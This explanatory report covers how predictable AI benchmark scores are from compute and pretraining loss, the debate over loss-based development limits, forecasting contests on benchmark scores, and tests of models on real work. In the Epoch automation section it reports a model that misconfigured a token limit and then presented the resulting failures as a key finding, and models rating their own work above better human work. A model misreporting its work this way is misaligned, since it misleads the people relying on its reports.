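According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that language models' benchmark scores are moderately predictable from training compute. Scores roughly follow an S-curve as compute grows, and they are especially hard to forecast before the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues tried both an S-curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% in their own index. The fits were almost identical, with an R² of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the cut-off line.

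Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. Suppose a forecast for each of 25 tasks is typically off by 20 points. If the errors are independent, the forecast of the average is typically off by only 20/√25 = 4 points. Errors shared by all tasks don't cancel, so if 5 points of the typical error come from a shared cause, such as unusually good training data, the forecast of the average is off by about 6 points, and adding more tasks cannot bring that below 5. Averaging also makes the curve of score against compute smoother, because scores on different tasks rise steeply at different levels of compute.

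Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing models and public leaderboards, which spared them the cost of training a series of models for the purpose. They reduced many benchmark scores to a few principal components, the weighted sums that Burnham later used to find "Claudiness". Within a family of models, each component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

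component = slope × log(compute) + constant

The restriction to families matters because models trained with the same amount of compute can score differently, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found when they compared older and newer open models.

### What ten times the compute adds to the index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits the same kind of line to its capability index:

C = k · ln(F) + b

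Here C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data.

The paper's central estimate of k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10) = 0.39 units. That equals 0.7 years of growth at the frontier, or about 9 points on the ECI scale. The next 0.39 units require another tenfold increase. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and a gain of that size would have taken about 500 times the compute with no change in methods.

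To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in methods or data. Only three model families, all from Meta and with four models each, had enough data. The researchers fitted a line to each family and averaged the slopes.

| Family | k | Gain from ten times the compute | As a share of a year's frontier growth | Compute increase worth a full year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
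| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 units | 75% | 21-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 84% | 16-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 50% | 98-fold |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | 70% | 26-fold |

The paper offers no explanation for LLaMA 3.1's low slope. One possibility was distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. This would flatten the line by making the smaller models perform better than their own compute would suggest, but as far as the researchers know, Meta did not distil them. The researchers distrust the slope but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

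Noise could account for much of the disagreement. If a family's largest model used ten times the compute of its smallest, an error of 0.1 units in the gap between them would change k by about 0.04, half the difference in k between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. But k may also really differ between training methods. If a new method raised k from 0.17 to 0.20 without changing the scores of models trained with 10^21 operations, a model trained with 10^25 operations would gain 0.03 × ln(10,000) = 0.28 units, about half a year's growth. The value of the method would then depend on the size of the training run. The researchers did not have enough data to test this.

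### Separating compute from calendar date

Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A simple regression on every model with a compute estimate therefore attributes some of the gains from methods to compute, though it uses far more data than a regression on three families.

This error can be large. Suppose each year's best model uses four times the compute of the previous year's, and better methods add 0.30 units a year. If k is 0.168, the extra compute adds 0.23 units a year, for a total gain of 0.53. An analyst who plotted only these models against compute would divide 0.53 by ln(4) and estimate k at 0.38, more than twice the true value.

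Real data include many models released at the same time but trained with different amounts of compute, which reduces the problem. Pooling all the models gave a k of 0.22, which the researchers expect to be too high. Adding release date to the regression attributes 0.37 units a year to the date and implies a k of about 0.12. The estimates from pooled models range about as widely as those from the three families.

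The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them nearly tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Why compute explains less about recent models

GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and, by the paper's estimate, used around a fifth of the training compute. On the Llama slope, a fivefold difference in compute would give Grok 4 a lead of 0.27 units, but GPT-5 scored higher, with 2.65 to Grok 4's 2.51.

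Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a leading closed model used. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that because Kaplan wrote "most", the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have used more.

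The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, so some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier a year later used less compute than those runs. Overestimating compute also distorts the regression. An analyst who assumes 5 × 10^26 operations for a model that used 10^26 will underrate its methods and data by 0.27 units, or about six months of frontier growth.

Even if compute totals were accurate, reinforcement learning would complicate their relation to scores. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that reinforcement learning almost matched pretraining in scale for Grok 4. Using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining only doubles the total, which should add 0.12 units on the Llama slope. But o1 scored 0.51 units above GPT-4o, a gain that would require about 21 times the compute on that slope. Compute used for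 reinforcement learning can evidently raise scores much more than the same amount used for pretraining, at least at first, so two models with the same total can have very different scores.

Part of o1's gain came from longer reasoning before each answer, which is not part of training compute. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled from the low to the maximum reasoning setting, with the same training compute. Longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning arrived together, as Epoch AI notes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

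Distillation and synthetic data (training text written by other models) let a model benefit from compute that is counted under other models. A distilled model's own training run can be small because it builds on a larger model's run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left distilled models out of its main regression, but developers often don't disclose which models are distilled. The paper suggests that even o3, a frontier model, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models in the 2025 data added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but made little difference to the average k, which fell only to 0.163.

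Kaplan believes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These views are compatible because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better methods, and a regression on each model's final training run leaves those experiments out.

### Pretraining loss and how it works

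On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should compare their models on this measure (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5) = 0.69, and if it gives 10%, the loss is 2.30. The loss on a whole text is the average over its N tokens:

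L = −(1/N) · Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

A model that predicts text better can also compress it better, because tokens to which it assigns high probability get shorter codes. At a loss of 0.904, OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o, the ideal code averages 1.30 bits per token. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 would make the same file about 3% smaller. Pachocki considers training models to predict tokens the main source of their intelligence, and he sees most other techniques as ways of harnessing it.

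Loss avoids several problems with benchmarks. It needs no answer key, and it can separate models that all score 97% on an exam. It also reflects better methods and data, which a count of training operations does not measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

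### The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on the same held-out sample of its code. Two joined straight lines fit these losses best when the bend is in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model, so the acceleration does not depend on that model.

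Larger training runs alone would not normally produce such a bend. In standard scaling laws, loss approaches a floor because text is partly unpredictable. Steady growth in compute removes a constant fraction of the loss above that floor each year. If the floor were 0.70, a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 in one year would remove half of the loss above it, and the next year's fall would be only 0.05. The yearly falls should therefore shrink unless compute starts to grow faster or methods start to improve faster.

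However, the measurements may exaggerate the bend. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its average loss per token rises from 0.90 to 0.95. That would hide more than two years of progress at METR's earlier rate and make the first line look too flat. It would not explain the steep fall since February, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but adds that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

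The choice of text is another possible cause. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that can improve pretraining. A larger share would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's code by more than it improved the model's other skills. Patel and Han (2026) avoided loss for a similar reason in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data differed, they judged that the models' losses on one fixed text would not be comparable, and used the average of ten easy benchmarks instead. In their experiments, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If the same is true at the frontier, a good deal of the progress comes from changes in data, which also make losses hard to compare.

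### Models with the same loss and different capability

OpenAI's ECI score rose by 27 points in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was little lower than GPT-4's. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from GPT-4.5, came after pretraining.

Since the bend, the index has sped up far less than the loss. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, at 156.2, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September. The gain works out to about 17 points a year, compared with a trend of 14, though the two models' scores may come from different releases of the index.

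In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and gave cases where loss and capability diverge. The table comes from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, and uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
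| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. These comparisons use only GPT-4o and later models, so the earlier tokenizer change does not affect them.

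The same table gives some support to loss as a measure of pretraining. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss, by 0.028, scores 10 points higher. But the same fall in loss does not seem to always bring the same gain in capability. If a fall of 0.028 always raised the index by 10 points, the recent fall of 0.156 a year would raise it by 56 points a year, over three times its actual rise. Either these two models are unrepresentative, or recent gains in predicting OpenAI's code have improved benchmark scores less than earlier gains did.

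Lower loss has also coincided with higher capability at Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, describes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index.

### The dispute over using loss as a limit

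Pachocki wants more than a research measure. He proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three objections to a limit based on it, which oaoage summarises:

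- Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers can change the figure through the make-up of the training or the format of the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The table of models with equal losses supports the first objection. A limit on loss also makes the second more serious, because it would give developers a reason to make their models look worse, whereas the usual incentive is to raise benchmark scores by training on material like the test. A developer could, for instance, train on less code of the kind in the test and lose little of the model's ability elsewhere.

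The third objection is strongest against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements. If one of those were a capability index, a developer could not avoid the limit simply by moving its effort to reinforcement learning. The index would have its own problems, including the choice of benchmarks and the revision of past scores. Kaplan also favours several measures, and Anthropic plans to track general capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

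Comparing developers would require a common test. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan compares only the slopes of the curves. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, since one company's code may be more repetitive and leave less room for improvement. Mowshowitz thinks the figures are still useful, because what matters most at first is how loss changes within one developer's series of models.

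Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. If larger training runs caused the fall in losses since February, the new models should continue the older models' curve at higher compute. If better methods or data caused it, the new models should lie below that curve.

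## Forecasting contests on benchmark scores

Score histories, indices and compute regressions all describe progress after it happened. Forecasts registered in advance show how progress compared with what informed people expected, and nobody can change them once the results are known. A surprising result can mean that progress was fast or that the forecasters predicted badly, so it matters who they were and what they knew.

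### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Some 60 to 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Their forecasts for 30 June 2022 were:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
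|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On MATH, the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. But the size of that miss depended on a single model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day of the deadline. If Minerva had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

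The prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide some intervals could be, but neither problem explains the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, around $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the interval. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

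Some forecasters did better in the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports best scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts Steinhardt had registered in July 2022. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, and Hypermind's forecasters did worst. Their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

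*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this contest as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. This claim fits the first year better than the second, when two of the forecasts were well calibrated. However, two questions are too few to establish anyone's forecasting skill.

### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

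Superforecasters are people with an excellent forecasting record, mostly on geopolitical questions. The original superforecasters were the top 2% in a US government tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

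| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Some of the gap may come from how closely each group followed the news. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, and Steinhardt attributes this to their not having predicted Minerva. The experts may have heard about Minerva before making their forecasts.

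Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 XPT questions with known answers. Expecting little change made the superforecasters less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. The superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

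### AI Digest's surveys for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey from late 2024 in which 421 people forecast AI progress through the end of 2025. Most had found it through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

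| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

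Across the five benchmarks combined, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. But only about four in ten respondents gave intervals, and Epoch AI may have calculated the share for OSWorld before it corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3%.

The median FrontierMath forecast looks nearly perfect because two errors cancelled out. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3 with a FrontierMath score of 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Their median was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points above it. Metaculus users overshot further, forecasting 64.7% in March 2025, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art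 performance on the MATH dataset* (2022).

Forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that developers were optimising for the test and that scores had entered a period of rapid growth. The median forecast of 88% was above the ceiling of roughly 84% implied by OpenAI's later audit. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, since the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks. But models can solve some faulty tasks from memory, so the 87% does not rule out a lower ceiling for models that don't rely on memorised solutions.

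Respondents' largest error was on Cybench, where they underestimated the score by 20 points. Several did not extrapolate from past scores, and many thought developers would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny.

Several of the top forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, for which she had registered her forecast a week before o3. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff, who ranked 10th, 16th and 41st, did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they also overestimated progress.

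The same post invited forecasts for 2026, with a deadline of 25 January. The survey covers the whole year, so final scoring is still to come. Cotra's own medians, published in January, were 169 on the ECI and a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative. She made that judgement ten months before the forecast period ends, so it is not a scored result.

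### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More than half of the experts were economists or think-tank staff, and only 63 were computer scientists, so "expert" covers a broader group here than in Steinhardt's comparison.

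Opinions on the panel vary widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, median forecasts were low for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

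Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, checked 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares these forecasts for the end of 2026 with the record:

| Question | Todd's forecast | Other panellists | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | Mostly lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
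| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | Mostly lower | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 6 hours | Mostly about 3 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath missed by 62 points, but some of that may come from the June 2026 corrections to about 40% of the problems. If models could get no credit on any of those problems before the corrections, the highest possible score on the version Todd was forecasting was about 60%. Todd still underestimated the pace of progress, since the best score on the old version had passed 32% a full year before the deadline.

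The results fell within Todd's intervals for three of his five panel forecasts, and in the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. He says this was because he had often placed his forecasts halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, and progress followed the faster one. He says he had also not appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

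Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about AI progress, AI experts as more accurate but still too pessimistic, and company leaders as slightly too optimistic, though he suggests that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, up to three times as long. The leaders' record comes from public statements rather than a contest. These statements rarely include probabilities, and an analyst who chooses which ones to score afterwards has more freedom than one who scores a fixed list of questions.

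### How often the errors went the same way

Sixteen of the group forecasts above clearly erred in one direction: four from Hypermind's first year, four from XPT, five from AI Digest and three from LEAP. Fourteen predicted slower progress than occurred, though two of these (FrontierMath and RE-Bench in 2025) were only slightly off. The other two, for altered CIFAR-10 images and SWE-bench Verified, predicted faster progress than occurred. The 16 forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests because MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath each appear twice, and one advance in language models can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

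The evidence on intervals is more mixed. Hypermind's 90% intervals missed two of four results in 2022, and its MMLU forecast missed badly again in 2023. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on AI's future ranking in programming contests. Their intervals were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. AI Digest's respondents did much better on benchmarks, but only 58% of their 80% intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the true figure.

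Not all older surveys were pessimistic. In 2016, 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, and about six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. At that point AI still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds well, but its essay writing was improving quickly, so forecasts that are about right overall can still be too early on some milestones and too late on others. According to another post on Planned Obsolescence, language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

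Forecast errors have not shrunk steadily. Hypermind's average error for 2022 was 13.5 percentage points, and AI Digest's for 2025 was 10.1 over the four benchmarks scored in percentages. Without MATH, Hypermind's average would have been 5.5, so that benchmark accounts for the entire improvement. LEAP's later forecasts of FrontierMath were off by more than 60 points. Individual forecasters do learn from their errors, as Steinhardt did between 2021 and 2022, but they can also overcorrect, as happened after o3.

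### People compared with simple extrapolation

Suppose an analyst at the end of 2025 wanted to predict the best FrontierMath score a year ahead, knowing only that it had risen from 2% to 40.7% in about 13 months.

| Method | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line in percentages | 76% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 95% |
| Cotra's index forecast of 169, converted to a FrontierMath score | 85% |
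| Best score by September 2026 | 94% |

All three beat Todd's 32%, though he made his forecast about four months earlier. The log-odds line came closest, but both lines in the table were calculated with hindsight, and the June corrections may have raised the score used to judge them. Cotra made her forecast in advance and lowered it to about 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top of the scale.

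The same rules fail badly just after a jump. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% in August 2024 to 72% that December. Extending that trend for another year gives 188% with a straight line in percentages and 99.7% with one in log-odds. The respondents' forecast of 88% was much closer to the actual 80.9%. People can recognise that a new method has caused an unusual jump, while a line through two points simply continues at the same rate.

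This problem affects a composite index less because jumps on different benchmarks partly average out. The ECI record was 154 when Cotra made her forecast and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Extending that trend for a year gave 169.5, almost the same as her forecast of 169. GPT-6 Astra's score was 169 in late October 2026, but only after revisions to the index had added three points.

The Forecasting Research Institute also extrapolated scores on ForecastBench, where AI models predict real events. Its *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025) projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later narrowed the estimate to November 2026. The best model's error score had fallen by 0.015 in a year and was still 0.017 above the superforecasters'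 score. By July 2026 models had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If so, they reached parity about four months earlier than projected, well within the 95% interval.

In XPT, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of them about rare events that did not happen or quantities that barely moved, whereas assuming no change would have forecast MATH scores poorly.

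### Forecasts made before the steep phase

When forecasters are unsure how fast models are improving, their score predictions are most uncertain for benchmarks near the floor. Suppose the best score is 2%, and the log-odds might rise by either 1.5 or 3 a year. After two years the score would be 29% in the slow case and 89% in the fast one. Starting from 90%, the same two rates would give 99.5% and nearly 100%. A well-calibrated interval for a new, hard benchmark therefore has to be very wide, and a median near the current score is likely to be far too low if scores reach the steep part of the S-curve early.

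Earlier benchmark results had shown that such jumps were possible. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release, much like the later jump on MATH.

Contests probably include more benchmarks of this kind than a random sample would. Organisers want questions whose answers are uncertain and important, so they tend to choose prominent new tests with plenty of room for improvement. Developers also have reason to work on these tests. Contests usually ask for the best score by any model, which can rise after one unexpected success but cannot fall after a disappointing release. A record of underestimates on these questions may therefore overstate how much people underestimate progress on an average test.

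### Using past errors in the next forecast

The forecasting record is a good reason to put more probability on high scores, especially for a benchmark near its floor, and to compare any forecast with a trend in log-odds or on an index before predicting slower progress. It does not justify adding a fixed correction to forecasts. Hypermind's 2022 forecast for MATH was 1.94 too low on the log-odds scale. Adding that amount to the 2025 median forecast for SWE-bench Verified would have raised it from 88% to 98%, further from the actual score.

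Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't show who is right about the longer term. AI Futures Project observes that AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, which would "naively" put the world on track for 2030. But respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much further AI must advance after passing those tests to reach human level.

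## Benchmark trends compared with performance on real work

Another way to check whether rising scores mean rising general capability is to give models work that somebody needed done anyway. Such studies are few and small, mainly because people have to do most of the grading.

### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* described how the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks to AI agents, which failed at all of them. Epoch AI ran a larger test that autumn. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six models did on 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had about as much context as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model got one attempt per task and no human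 help.

People graded the results against the requirements Epoch AI sets for its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

Models that score 65% may be less than two thirds of the way to automation, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one.

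Hong tested newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tied at the top of the ECI. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work.

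The 17-point gap is uncertain because it is based on only 11 tasks, all from one small research organisation. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the average gap would be about 17 ± 17 points, and a larger variation would make the interval include zero. A gap in this direction is still plausible, since Burnham's earlier analysis found that Claude models did better on office tasks than their general capability would suggest.

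No model met the standard on any of the 11 tasks, which is stronger evidence because a model that could fully do a quarter of such tasks would fail all 11 only about 4% of the time. However, the tasks slightly understate what models can do at Epoch AI, which had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

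### Experienced developers and project maintainers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that measured whether AI helps people work faster, not whether it can replace them. In the trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or prohibited for each task. When allowed AI, most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

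Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Users' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement, since the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, AI appeared to speed developers up, whereas it had slowed them down in the first trial. With newer tools, developers from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Both trials predate the current models, and developers' reluctance to work without AI makes the experiment harder to repeat.

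METR also checked whether AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests are good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so METR adjusted the AI models' acceptance rates to account for this. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores. The AI fixes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the gap may have changed. The models also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, which human contributors normally do.

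### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) both compare a model's finished work with a professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes both benchmarks' designs and gives the best scores as of February 2026.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
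| Origin | Experts wrote them for the test | Clients had paid for the work |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| At least as good as the professional | 74% | 4% |

The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. Other experts compared the results without knowing which came from AI. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%, for a combined 74%.

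GDPval's tasks are still tidier than most office work, because each comes with all the relevant files and no irrelevant ones. Some have also become easier with time, because about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One, for example, asks for a forecast of the energy market for the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

Scores on the RLI started very low but have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score was 2.5% when the benchmark was released in October 2025.

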